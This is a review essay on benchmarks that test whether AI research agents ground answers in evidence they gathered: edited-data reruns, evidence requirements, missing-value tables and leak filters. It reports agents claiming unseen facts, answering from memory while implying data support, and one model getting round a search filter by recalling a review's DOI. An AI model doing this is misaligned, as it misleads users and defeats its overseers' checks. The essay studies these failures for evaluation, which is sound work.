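Because researchers can't inject faults into a shopping website, *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses evidence requirements that people wrote for 220 tasks on live English and Korean websites. For example, if a user asks for compact furniture for occasional guests, the agent has to find evidence that the item can serve as a bed, suits a small space and has the right dimensions. Any product that meets these requirements is acceptable.

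An LLM judge reads the agent's screenshots and decides whether the answer appears to complete the task, whether the required evidence appeared on screen, and whether that evidence supports the answer's main claims. The table shows the percentage of tasks that passed as each requirement was added, for agents built on three commercial models:

| Agent | Language | Task appears complete | Required evidence also seen | Claims also supported |
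|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | English | 87.1 | 70.0 | 55.7 |
| Claude | English | 80.0 | 57.1 | 35.7 |
| GPT | English | 70.0 | 61.4 | 51.4 |
| Gemini | Korean | 81.3 | 70.7 | 45.3 |
| Claude | Korean | 74.0 | 42.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT | Korean | 56.7 | 44.0 | 27.3 |

The extra requirements can change which agent looks better. On the English tasks, Claude was 10 points ahead of GPT by apparent success, but almost 16 points behind when claims also had to be supported.

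In one run, a user asked what the health website WebMD says about burnout. The agent answered that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition tied to stress and emotional exhaustion. But the agent had reached only a page of search results with headings such as "Diabetes Burnout" and "Parental Burnout", and the statement never appeared on screen. Across both languages, 12.7% of Gemini's runs looked successful without the required evidence. In another 21.8%, the agent saw the required evidence but claimed more than the evidence supported.

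Agents didn't necessarily need longer runs to support their answers. On the Korean tasks, Gemini's fully supported successes took 15.9 steps on average, compared with 18.9 for all its apparent successes.

The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, agreed with human labels on 91% of the decisions in a sample of 126 runs. Three people also reviewed 27 Gemini runs that the judge had flagged for missing evidence, and all three agreed with it on 25. Most disagreements involved visual evidence. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the judge's written summary of the screenshots left out the relevant detail.

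### Discounting conclusions for missing results

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) built the lists from 30 published neuroscience papers. GPT-5-Pro turned each paper into a research tree containing the paper's topic, its subtopics, the studies under each subtopic and their results. The tree also specifies which subtopics an agent must explore before moving on to others. Language models checked the trees, and people reviewed the problems the models flagged.

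The agent starts with only the topic. It proposes a subtopic, then describes a study. At each step, the software compares the proposal with the options in the tree and accepts it if it is close enough in meaning to one of them. Otherwise it gives the agent a hint, and the fourth hint names the intended move. The agent then reads the result of the paper's own study and chooses whether to repeat the study, explore another subtopic or write its conclusions.

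An LLM judge compares these conclusions with the paper's. For each of the paper's conclusions *c*, the score *S*(*c*) is 1.0 if the agent recovered it, 0.6 if it recovered part of it, and 0 if it missed it or got it wrong. Each conclusion also has a set of required results, which gives the evidence support ratio:

*p*(*c*) = genuine required results that the agent saw / all required results

The overall score weights each conclusion by this ratio:

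*Q* = Σ *p*(*c*) × *S*(*c*)

Take an invented paper with three conclusions:

| Conclusion | Judge's score *S* | Required results seen | Support ratio *p* | *p* × *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.4 |

The agent would score 2.6 out of 3 on its answers alone, but its *Q* is 1.4. It gets no credit for B, which it must have guessed, remembered or inferred from other results.

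Cui defines *Q* as a sum, but all the published scores are below 0.3, so they are presumably averages per conclusion. On that scale, the agent in the example would score 0.47. The tested models, all from 2025, did as follows:

| Model | Conclusion score | Subtopics explored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.295 | 35.3% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 0.290 | 33.5% |
| o3 | 0.279 | 33.7% |
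| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.272 | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.218 | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.201 | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.164 | 26.2% |

Every agent stopped after exploring about a third of the subtopics or fewer, and more reasoning effort didn't make GPT-5 explore further. This is probably much of the reason conclusion scores were low, because an agent that skips most subtopics will lack many of the required results and can't score well even if everything it concludes is true.

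Multiplying correctness by evidence also hides which was missing. A score of 0.3 could come from an agent that stated many true conclusions with little evidence, or from one that gathered plenty of evidence and misread it. Kwok and colleagues and Nam and colleagues avoid this problem by using separate scores.

The ratio also gives an agent half credit for having half the required results, even when those results can't support its conclusion. For example, an agent with a timing for only one of two versions of a program can't compare them, but it still gets half credit if it correctly says that the new version is slower.

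### Injecting fake results

Cui's environment can also replace a real result with a plausible false one that contradicts the paper. Cui counted a fake as caught if the agent's next move was to repeat the study. As fakes became more common, agents generally repeated studies more often, but they still missed many fakes. When Cui showed models the fake results in isolation and asked whether each was scientifically valid, many models were right only about half the time. During an investigation, agents could catch an even smaller share of the fakes.

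Cui concludes that long investigations erode critical judgement, because an agent trying to keep its story coherent pays less attention to results that don't fit. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Agents repeated studies with fake results far more often than those with real ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. An agent can catch fewer fakes than random guessing would and still have better judgement. Suppose an agent repeats the study after 30% of fake results and 2% of real ones. Its decision to repeat then has a likelihood ratio of 15 in favour of the result being fake. A model that calls half of all results invalid at random would catch 50% of the fakes, but its verdicts would have a ratio of 1 and carry no information about which results are fake.

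It is also unclear how often an agent should catch the invented results. The prompt invited agents to repeat a study if its results looked unreliable, but didn't warn them that some results were invented. An agent that accepts a plausible result from its only source, and changes its conclusion to match, may be responding reasonably to its evidence. An agent that remembers the original paper can reject the invented result from memory, so prior-knowledge leakage would look like good critical judgement in this test.

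Fake results also lower the conclusion score directly, because the support ratio counts only genuine results. An agent that ignores a fake result and states the correct conclusion still loses credit if it never obtains the genuine result.

### Two worlds that look the same

Bronder doesn't need a list of evidence for each conclusion, because a program tries every value that the missing table entry could hold.

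In one task, a candidate qualifies only if three fields all contain "yes". Lucas has "yes" in all three, while Emma has it in two and her third field is missing. The model has to name the only qualifying candidate or report that the evidence doesn't establish one. Lucas is the correct answer if Emma's missing value is "no", but if it is "yes", both qualify and the model should report that no single candidate is established.

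Every prompt had two hidden worlds of this kind, which looked the same to the model. The prompt said that a missing value was unknown, not false. It also prohibited assumptions and explained how to look up the value with one tool call.

A "yes" for Emma would mean that two candidates qualified. Qwen3-32B's reasoning included this possibility, but the model didn't count Emma because it couldn't confirm that she qualified, and it reported Lucas as established.

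Bronder ran each of 256 prompts twice with different random seeds. The model made such unsupported claims in 33 of the 512 first responses (6.4%). These came from 31 prompts, and for 29 of them, only one of the two runs produced an unsupported claim. An evaluator who runs each prompt once can therefore easily miss the failure.

The rate also varied a lot between experiments. It was 33% in the separate run of 64 cases, where 11 of the 21 unsupported claims were right by luck. In two smaller experiments that followed it, the rate was about 6%, close to the rate in the 512-response run.

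### Replaying the unsupported claims

To find out what would make the model reconsider, Bronder restored each of the 33 conversations to the point just after the unsupported claim. The software then added a reply from the lookup tool, which the model hadn't called, and let the model answer again. Each conversation continued in three versions, with the same random seed and tool replies that differed by only one character:

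| What the reply revealed | Changed its answer | Kept its answer |
|---|---|---|
| A value that undermined the answer | 33 | 0 |
| A value that supported the answer | 0 | 33 |
| No value | 0 | 33 |

The single character was a code letter, and the prompt explained what each letter meant. Bronder varied the meanings between prompts so that the model couldn't succeed by always withdrawing its answer when it saw a particular letter.

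The reply with no value serves as a control. It gave the model another turn to notice that the value was missing, but the model never withdrew its claim, even though the correct answer was still that the evidence established no candidate. When the model did get the value, it used it correctly every time. This suggests that its mistake was answering without the value rather than misinterpreting it.

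With only 33 cases, the true correction rate could be as low as 91%. The task was also easy, since the model only had to look up a letter in a key it had already seen. Every correction involved withdrawing a claim, so the experiment didn't test whether a model that had said "not established" would commit to an answer once the evidence supported one.

In the 64-case run, whenever a program detected an unsupported claim, it looked up the missing value and asked the model to answer again. After 21 extra calls, all 64 answers were correct and supported. The 11 answers that had been correct by luck stayed the same but were now supported by evidence. A check against the answer key could have found only the 10 wrong answers.

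The Gemma 4 setup always looked up the value, so there were no unsupported claims to replay. The lookups may reflect good judgement about when evidence is missing, or just a habit of calling the tool. Tables with complete evidence would have distinguished the two, but Bronder gave Gemma none. The model also ran with sampling settings recommended for Qwen instead of Google's.

Bronder, an independent researcher, is the study's only author. The raw data are in a private repository. Language models did a large part of the work, including drafting the paper. The results cover two model setups and two kinds of small artificial table. Another group should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact figures.

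The detection rule would also be too strict for most real investigations. Under this rule, a definite answer is unsupported if any possible value of the missing field would change it. That is fair when the model can report only "established" or "not established", but some unknown fact could overturn almost any empirical conclusion. If past records show that fields like Emma's contain "no" 99% of the time, an agent that gives Lucas a probability of 0.99 has a supported conclusion without making the call. The rule ignores priors, so it can't count this conclusion as supported.

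### Routes that the list leaves out

The list should name the facts an agent needs rather than the steps it should take to get them, because the agent may have good evidence that the evaluator didn't think of. In the nightly-job example, it might find the old version's running time in last month's monitoring records. If the list required the agent to run the old version, the evaluator would wrongly mark its conclusion as unsupported. The list should instead require the agent to find out how long the old version took.

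Kwok and colleagues accept only one evidence path per fault and acknowledge that this can penalise valid alternatives. *Cloud-OpsBench* allows several sets of evidence for the same diagnosis and doesn't require the agent's commands to follow a fixed sequence. That should reduce wrong penalties, but an agent can still find a valid path that nobody listed.

To test whether different people would write the same requirements, Nam and colleagues had two annotators independently write lists for 50 tasks. A third judged the lists equivalent for 48. This shows that the lists are reproducible, but they may still be incomplete, because two people following the same guidelines can overlook the same alternative. Evaluators can also disagree about how direct the evidence must be. In one run, a human annotator and a GPT judge accepted an answer based on search results, while judges built on Qwen and Gemini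 required the agent to open the city's alerts page.

Cui's research trees give an agent the least freedom to take a different route from the original researchers. If an agent proposes a sound experiment that they never ran, the environment has no result for it. The software either treats the proposal as close enough to one of the paper's studies or rejects it and gives hints that lead the agent towards one.

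An agent can also open everything on the list and then answer from memory. In Cui's tests, every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its training cutoff. Recalled knowledge may have helped the agents on older papers, even though the score requires them to see the evidence. However, the newer papers may have been harder, and some of the cutoff dates are uncertain.

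## Experiments that change the evidence and rerun the agent

An agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 was asked which of four genes researchers had used to identify endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. Its data file recorded how active each gene was in each cell, but Zhang and Li had deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the file. The agent wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list", but still answered PECAM1 as "the only option left" and received full marks on the benchmark.

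Zhang and Li found the problem by editing the file and running the agent again. On the intact file, the same agent's log had looked like a careful analyst's, so an evaluator who saw only that run would have had little reason to doubt that the answer came from the data.

### What a single run cannot show

Zhang and Li prove that no grader can tell from one run whether an agent's answer depends on its evidence. For any run on the original data, two different agents could make the same tool calls, see the same results and answer PECAM1. If an experimenter then swaps the values of PECAM1 and another option, PAX7, so that PAX7 is now the most active gene in endothelial cells, one agent changes its answer to PAX7 and the other still answers PECAM1.

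A grader's score is a function *M*(*τ*, *a*, *k*) of the work log *τ*, the answer *a* and the answer key *k*. Suppose two agents produce the same *τ* and *a* on the original data, but only one agent's answer depends on the data. Both runs get the same score, so the score can't show which kind of agent produced a run, however closely the grader reads the log.

This rules out certainty, but a log can still make one explanation more probable than another, just as a slow reading is evidence, but not proof, that the code change was at fault. The same argument limits Zhang and Li's own method, because two agents could give the same answers on every edited file an evaluator tries and differ on the next one.

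### From missing inputs to edited ones

A simpler test is to take the evidence away and see how often the answer is still right. Researchers have done this for years with natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier that saw only the second sentence. On the widely used SNLI dataset, it was right 69% of the time because some words in the second sentence were enough to predict the label. Always giving the most common label would have been right 34% of the time.

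A high score of this kind shows that a model could ignore the missing input, but not that it does so when the input is available. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that simple models could get right by such shortcuts and rewrote the context to change the correct label. A model that saw the full text gave the new label 75% to 90% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of change, and 42% of the time for the eighth.

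A low score isn't much reassurance either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes shortcuts that appear only when a model is given more of the input. For example, a single noun from the first sentence can reveal the answer when combined with the second sentence.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) made editing test examples a general method for evaluating models. Experts make small changes to an example, usually ones that change the right answer, and a model counts as consistent only if it answers every version correctly. Gardner and colleagues warn that these tests can reveal a failure but can't confirm that a model is sound, because nobody can try every possible edit.

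The same reasoning applies to the Claude agents that answered 83% of Zhang and Li's questions without data. They could have answered most of the questions from memory, but the 83% figure doesn't measure how often they did so when they had the data.

### Three edited versions of each file

Zhang and Li began with 193 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published single-cell studies. They looked for questions that one statistic could decide. For the PECAM1 question, the statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and the data support whichever option has the largest difference. The researchers registered each statistic in advance, so they couldn't choose one afterwards to suit the results.

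Only 22 questions had a suitable statistic. For four of these, the original data didn't support the benchmark's answer key, and in one case the gene given in the key was missing from the files. An agent that followed its evidence on those questions could have been marked wrong. Zhang and Li dropped the four questions, which left 18.

They then made three edited versions of the data for each question. For PECAM1, these were:

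| Version | Edit | Answer the data now support |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | Shuffle the cells and genes, rename the cells and donors | PECAM1 |
| Withdrawn | Delete PECAM1 | None |
| Reversed | Swap the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell | PAX7 |

Other questions needed different edits. For example, to reverse the answer to a question about which cell type was most common, the researchers removed some cells of that type. They recomputed the statistic after every edit and used the edited version only if the result came out as intended.

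Agents also read the information stored with the data. During development, one agent worked out from an old file name in a compressed file's header that two datasets had been swapped. Some files also held precomputed summaries that would have shown the original pattern. Zhang and Li therefore passed every version, including the original, through one program that removed the summaries and wrote uniform headers. Each run used the same prompt in a new, randomly named folder, without web access. An audit of 2,944 runs found no agent that had looked outside its folder or found the answer key.

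### Four routes to a correct answer

Under evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA), a correct answer counts only if the agent also responds correctly when the evidence is changed. When the evidence is withdrawn, the agent must change its answer or report that the data can't support one. When the evidence is reversed, it must give the newly supported answer.

The preserved version is a check that agents don't change their answers merely because someone has edited the file. It isn't part of the score.

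The agent's responses to the withdrawn and reversed versions sort correct answers into four routes. The table applies them to the 16 runs on the PECAM1 question, all of which were correct on the original data:

| Route | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived from the data | Reacts | Answers PAX7 | 3 |
| By elimination | Answers PECAM1 as before | Answers PAX7 | 2 |
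| Reacts only to removal | Reacts | Answers PECAM1 | 0 |
| Recalled | Answers PECAM1 as before | Answers PECAM1 | 11 |

Accuracy on this question is 16 out of 16, and EGA is 3 out of 16. (Elsewhere, a few runs fit none of the routes because the agent moved to a third option or gave no answer after the reversal.)

The three derived runs all came from Claude Haiku 4.5. It still chose PECAM1 after the deletion, since it had to choose something, but it reported that the data weren't enough to answer the question. The recalled runs included every run by Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.

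The route names describe patterns of answers, and nobody observed an agent recalling anything. The elimination route is particularly hard to interpret because an agent might rule out the other three genes in either of two ways. It might remember that they mark other kinds of cell, or it might look them up in the file and find that none is especially active in endothelial cells. If one of the four options must be right, as a multiple-choice question implies, those measurements do support PECAM1. The agent gets no credit under EGA in either case.

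EGA can also be too high. An agent that switches from PECAM1 to another gene after the deletion counts as having reacted, even if nothing in the file supports its new choice. Zhang and Li therefore also report a strict version, which requires the agent to say that the data are insufficient to decide.

### What the agents did

Zhang and Li ran the Claude models in Claude Code and two GPT-5.6 models in Codex CLI, three times on each version. They ran Biomni, an agent designed for biomedical research, once on each version with Sonnet 5 as its model. The table gives percentages for the 18 questions:

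| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Credit after withdrawal | Followed the reversal | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 78 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100 | – | 72 | 67 | 39 |

The three Claude Code agents averaged 95% accuracy but only 41% EGA. Their answers on the preserved files matched their original answers 98% of the time, the same rate as between two runs on identical data. Random variation therefore explains little of the results on the other versions.

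After the researchers withdrew the evidence, these agents still earned 77% of the available credit. In 35% of runs, they reported that they couldn't answer the question from the data, but in 84% of those runs they gave the answer in the key anyway. When the researchers reversed the evidence, the agents followed the data in 61% of runs and still gave the answer in the key in 30%.

Haiku was the least accurate agent and had the highest EGA. Part of its lead came from changing its answer when evidence was withdrawn without saying that anything was missing. On the strict measure, all the agents fell to between 17% and 28%, and the ranking was still the reverse of the accuracy ranking. I wouldn't read much into the order, because the 95% intervals for how often the agents followed reversals are wide and overlap, at 39% to 80% for Opus and 52% to 91% for Haiku.

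The intervals are wide because there are only 18 questions. The Claude agents never followed the reversal on two of them. On six, including one of those two, they got full credit in every run where the researchers had withdrawn the evidence. Building and checking each edit by hand takes a lot of work, and every version needs its own runs.

The 18 questions also seem easier to answer from memory than the rest of BAISBench. *HeurekaBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 53% of BAISBench's questions without data. The two GPT-5.6 models answered about 80% of Zhang and Li's selection without data. The models and prompts differed, so the selection may not explain the whole gap. But six of the 18 questions ask for marker genes, the genes biologists use to recognise a cell type, and the Claude agents answered 96% of those without data. An EGA of 41% may therefore be lower than the same agents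 would get on less familiar material.

In *scBench-Long*, a separate team (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) saw similar behaviour after swapping two labels in a dataset of immune and tumour cells and leaving the measurements unchanged. Many models relabelled the result to fit the expected biology, or followed the data partway and then overgeneralised. The team made only one edit to one task, so the result doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

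### Hiding the gene names

The agents might have failed to follow reversals because they couldn't analyse the data well enough. Zhang and Li tested this by making the same edits to the ten questions with coded gene names. The table shows what changed, in percent:

| Agent | Followed the reversal, names shown | Names hidden | EGA, names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 60 | 100 | 37 | 60 |
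| Sonnet 5 | 43 | 97 | 23 | 67 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 70 | 83 | 57 | 80 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 53 | 93 | 20 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 53 | 87 | 23 | 53 |

For the Claude agents combined, the share of runs that followed the reversal rose from 58% to 93%, and EGA rose from 39% to 69%. Poor analysis therefore explains few of the failures. The models still recognised one of the ten studies from its background description, but the share rose similarly without that study, from 54% to 93%.

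Withdrawal improved less, with credit for the keyed answer after the researchers deleted its evidence falling only from 79% to 52%. One agent explained that "G21386 is not in the dataset, so C was chosen by elimination". It knew nothing about the coded genes, so it must have ruled out the other options from their measurements. I think that is a reasonable inference from gathered evidence when the format guarantees one right answer, so the 69% would be an underestimate.

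One of Zhang and Li's comparisons doesn't fit the idea that prior knowledge competes with the data. Agents followed 62% of reversals on questions they had answered correctly without data, and 57% on questions they had answered incorrectly. If prior knowledge competed with the data, they should have followed fewer reversals on the questions they could answer from memory. But the comparison is across different questions, and a correct answer on a four-option question is a crude sign of how strongly an agent believes it. Hiding the names is the better test because it compares the same questions.

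### How graders scored the same runs

Zhang and Li also used the edited files to test the graders. They took pairs of runs on reversed data, one that followed the reversal and one that didn't, and calculated how often the grader preferred the run that followed it, counting ties as half. A grader that rewards following the evidence should score close to 1.

The benchmark's score was 0.11. The benchmark always gives zero to a run that follows a reversal, because the run's answer no longer matches the key. Such a run can never win a pair, so the 0.11 comes from ties with runs that chose a third option, which also scores zero.

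LLM judges nearly always preferred the run that matched the answer key. The judge built on Opus 5.5 scored 0.12 and the one built on GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.10. Both could have done better, because they saw the question, the key and a shortened work log, which often showed that the evidence was missing or supported a different answer. But nobody told them that the data might have been edited.

The agents' own reports were more informative. Agents said that the data fully supported their answer in 84% of the cases where they followed a reversal, compared with only 13% of the cases where they kept the old key.

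### What each repair fixed

Some of the failures came from the answer format. In one run, Sonnet 5 found that the gene it needed was missing, called its answer "a low-confidence extrapolation", and got full credit. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer" to every question, Sonnet chose it on the same data.

Across the Claude agents, the extra option reduced credit after withdrawal from 77% to 31%. The agents never chose it on intact data, so it did no harm there. It helped much less after reversals, where credit for the old key fell from 30% to 21%. This makes sense because the reversed data are enough to determine an answer.

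Another repair was to tell the judges to give low scores to answers the agent's own analysis didn't support, even if they matched the key. The score on reversed pairs rose to 0.83 for the Opus judge and 0.73 for the GPT judge. For example, three agents running on different software had each reported that their file contained no cells from deep tooth decay, then named a gene as more active in deep decay because of its known function. The Opus judge lowered its score for each from 7 out of 10 to 3. It still gave too much credit to some other answers that lacked evidence, and Zhang and Li didn't check the judges against human graders.

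Neither repair helps when the agent responds correctly to the data but its answer is too inaccurate to pass. This happened on four synthetic genetics problems from another benchmark, GeneBench-Pro. In one, Opus estimated a difference between two groups as 1.87, but the true value was 2.40. After the researchers swapped the groups, Opus answered −1.87, and the true value was −2.40. The grader gave both answers zero, the same scores Opus would have received if it had ignored the swap.

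Zhang and Li address this by comparing the agent's new answer with what the edit should have done to its previous answer. By this measure, 53% of the Claude agents' answers changed correctly. Repeated runs on unchanged data agreed only 47% of the time, which means much of the inconsistency was ordinary variation between runs. The method works only when the evaluator knows exactly how an edit changes the right answer, as with these synthetic data.

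A more drastic option is to stop the model from deciding what to accept. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha, 2026) describes DiscoPER, a system in which a language model writes each hypothesis as a program. The system runs the program on one part of the data and then once on a held-back part. It accepts the hypothesis only if the effect is large enough and statistically significant in both. The model can take an idea from memory, but the idea still has to pass the test. This won't catch a badly chosen test or a misleading description of the result.

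### Should the agent have believed the file?

The main objection to EGA is that a well-informed agent should distrust data that contradict established facts. By Carnap's principle of total evidence, it shouldn't set those facts aside just because someone gives it a dataset. Suppose an agent gives PECAM1 a prior probability of 0.99, and the reversed data count against it by 10 to 1. The prior odds of 99 fall to 9.9, which is a probability of 0.91. The agent should keep its answer, but EGA would count this as a failure.

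Whether 10 to 1 is realistic depends on how often files contain mistakes. If PECAM1 is the right marker, PAX7 would appear in its place only through an error such as a column mix-up. If the agent expects such a mix-up in one file in 100, the evidence against PECAM1 is at most 100 to 1, which would lower a prior of 0.99 to about 0.5. For a marker as well known as PECAM1, the prior should be well above 0.99, so a mix-up is the more likely explanation.

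In another reversed file, the researchers had moved the values for the gene RHO from the eye's rod cells to its cone cells. Sonnet found that RHO was about 70 times as active in cones as in rods, although biologists know it as a rod gene. It wrote that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated" and that it had answered "from known biology, not from the RHO data". Its explanation was close to what had happened, and it told the reader where its answer came from. I would call that a supported conclusion, but it gets no credit under EGA.

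Some questions are also worded so that changing the data doesn't change the correct answer. The PECAM1 question asks which marker "was used" to identify the cells, and swapping two columns in a file doesn't change which gene the original researchers used.

Zhang and Li reply that most of the runs that kept the key never mentioned a conflict, which is a good answer to the objection. An agent whose probability drops from 0.99 to 0.91 may keep its conclusion, but it has still seen evidence against it and should say so. Otherwise, a reader will assume that the data support the conclusion. The agents rarely claimed full support from the data in these runs, but a reader can't tell from a label such as "partially supports" that the file points to a different gene.

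They also reply that agents followed reversals that look biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often than reversals overall (67% compared with 61%). If agents had failed because they distrusted impossible-looking data, they should have failed far less often on the ordinary-looking reversals.

I find this reply less convincing. The overall figure includes the ordinary reversals, and the rate for the 11 questions about gene activity was 58%. Two of the seven questions about proportions also allow a second defensible analysis, as Zhang and Li acknowledge. Without those two, agents followed 80% of the reversals on proportions. But that average comes from only five questions, so it can't settle the argument either way. Agents always followed the reversal on four of them and never did on the fifth.

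Hiding the gene names doesn't distinguish a stubborn agent from a perfect Bayesian either, because both would follow the data more often once they couldn't rely on what they remembered about the genes.

What the agent should do depends on how reliable its files are. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show this for models that answer from supplied documents as well as from memory. If a share *π* of the documents is right, a system that follows the same rule whatever *π* is has an average score of

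*S*(*π*) = *π* × (score on right documents) + (1 − *π*) × (score on wrong documents)

A rule that suits reliable documents scores badly when many are wrong. Pham Van and Tran tested methods on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and scored each by the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions. Methods that followed the supplied facts or left the choice to the model scored 64 to 72 when the facts were right and −57 to −74 when they were wrong. Two methods that consulted the model's memory first avoided such low scores when the facts were wrong, but scored only 40 and 1 when the facts were right.

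EGA rewards an agent for always following the file, which is the best rule only when files are very reliable. An evaluator could make the test fairer by stating how reliable the files are, or by asking separately what the file supports and what the agent believes. With separate questions, an agent could answer PAX7 to one and PECAM1 to the other without being penalised.

Agents do give up some beliefs when the data contradict them. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, had Claude Opus 4.6 analyse simulated light signals from electrons and muons. In five runs, the prompt included the false claim that a larger share of the electrons' light would arrive early. The agent found that the share was about twice as large for muons and rejected the claim every time. A claim in a prompt is probably easier for a model to abandon than a fact that appeared many times in its training data, and the task required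 the agent to measure this quantity.

In one of those runs, the agent then recommended a different measurement, the spread of arrival times. It claimed that the muons' path alone spreads their light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave a total spread of 6.73 nanoseconds at the shortest distance. Reversing one fact would not have caught this error, because the agent followed the evidence on that fact and contradicted its evidence elsewhere in the report.

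## Ways to separate recalled knowledge from gathered evidence

Zhang and Li could reverse the evidence on PECAM1 because it was in a file they controlled. An evaluator can't edit the whole web, and an agent that searches it may have been trained on many of the same pages. The evaluator needs another way to separate what the agent found during the task from what it recalled from training.

Asking an agent to separate its recalled knowledge from the evidence it gathered doesn't solve the problem. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), language models can't reliably judge which of their facts predate a given day, so telling them to ignore everything later doesn't work.

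Recalled knowledge also affects which evidence an agent gathers. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where the key information in several search agents' queries first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries started from the model's own reasoning rather than from retrieved material, and the share passed 60% later in a run. An agent that already suspects a code change will search for reports of faulty code changes, and its memory will influence which results it believes.

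### One question, three leaks

In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Suppose an evaluator puts this question to a model in 2025 and tells it to use only what people knew in 2021. The model has three ways to answer "no" without forecasting anything:

- It may have learned in training that she died in 2022.
- It may open a web page from 2021 that someone updated after her death.
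- It may reason that she would have turned 100 in 2026, so an evaluator who already has an answer in 2025 must have a "no".

The last of these comes from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which compares it to a question from a time traveller. If a visitor from 2035 who knows the answer asks whether we will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be "yes", because a "no" couldn't be known until 2040.

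A search can leak information about a benchmark question without revealing its answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results whose URLs reveal a benchmark's name or a question's identifier, pages whose context narrows the search, and pages that contain both the question and its answer, which the agent only has to copy.

Fixing one leak may not fix the others. Blocking web pages doesn't affect what a model remembers, and the wording of a question about last week's news can still reveal the answer.

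### Switching off the search tool

The simplest check is to take away the search tool and count how many questions the model still gets right. Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) did this in *Think Big, Search Small*. In their system, a planner breaks each question into smaller ones, a searcher looks those up, and a writer composes the final answer from the searcher's reports. They wanted to compare planners and searchers, and a writer that could answer without those reports would have hidden the differences.

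Cai and colleagues first filtered out 256 questions that the planner answered without sending a query. They then tested models without search on 3,869 questions from five public benchmarks. DeepSeek matched the reference answer exactly 36.7% of the time and Qwen3-32B did so 18.6% of the time, so they made Qwen the writer. DeepSeek's score shows that the filter missed many questions a model could answer from memory, since an agent can know an answer and search anyway.

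An agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 37.2% when it did its own searching and writing. Cai and colleagues don't say which DeepSeek model they ran without search, but if it was the same one, searching raised the score by less than one percentage point.

Qwen's 18.6% also matters. The best systems with Qwen as the writer scored about 42%, so its memory alone could account for up to 44% of their correct answers. Cai and colleagues conclude that Qwen's correct answers depend on the search results and not on memory, but their numbers don't fully support this. The planner's memory can also reach the writer, because the writer sees the planner's questions, which can name a person the planner remembered. The prompt forbids guesses in these questions, but the planner may not always comply.

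Benchmarks that are supposed to require long searches have the same problem. *LiveBrowseComp* tested recent models without tools on four of these benchmarks. Their scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5%. These figures count a question as correct if any of four attempts is right, so they include answers that a model reaches only after several guesses.

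As with the tests that hid one of two sentences, a low score doesn't rule out memory, because a model may recognise a name only after a search result mentions something related.

The check doesn't change the agent's normal working conditions, so the evaluation loses little realism. It loses more if the evaluator discards every question the model can answer unaided, because the remaining questions are more obscure than those most people ask. They also exclude cases where an expert would rightly answer from knowledge and look up only the details.

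### Blocking the answer key

A systematic review gathers the studies on a medical question and draws a conclusion from all of them. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciConBench, a benchmark built from the reviews in the Cochrane database. It had 9,107 questions in January 2026 and 9,214 by October. The agent receives the question a review addressed and writes a one-paragraph conclusion from the studies it finds on the web.

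The review is usually on the web too. Agents retrieved the conclusions of Cochrane reviews even though their prompt included an instruction not to rely on those reviews. Jung and colleagues therefore put a filter, which they call a clean room, between the agents and their search tools. It removes search results that come from Cochrane's websites, have "Cochrane" or the review's title in their titles, or date from after the review. It also blocks any page whose text contains "Cochrane" or the review's title.

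The researchers checked 150 tool outputs by hand and found that the filter had blocked every copy of a target review and about 97% of all leaks. About 7% of what it blocked was harmless. The leaks it missed were indirect, such as news coverage of a review.

Agents can find ways around the filter that its designers didn't expect. DeepSeek-V4-Pro remembered a review's DOI, the permanent identifier of a published article, and used it to fetch the text containing the answer from another online database. The researchers have since blocked this route.

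To score a conclusion, software splits it into single facts and does the same with the review's own conclusion. An LLM judge then compares the two:

precision = (share of the agent's facts that the review supports) × (1 − share that it contradicts)

recall = share of the review's facts that the agent's conclusion covers

factual F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

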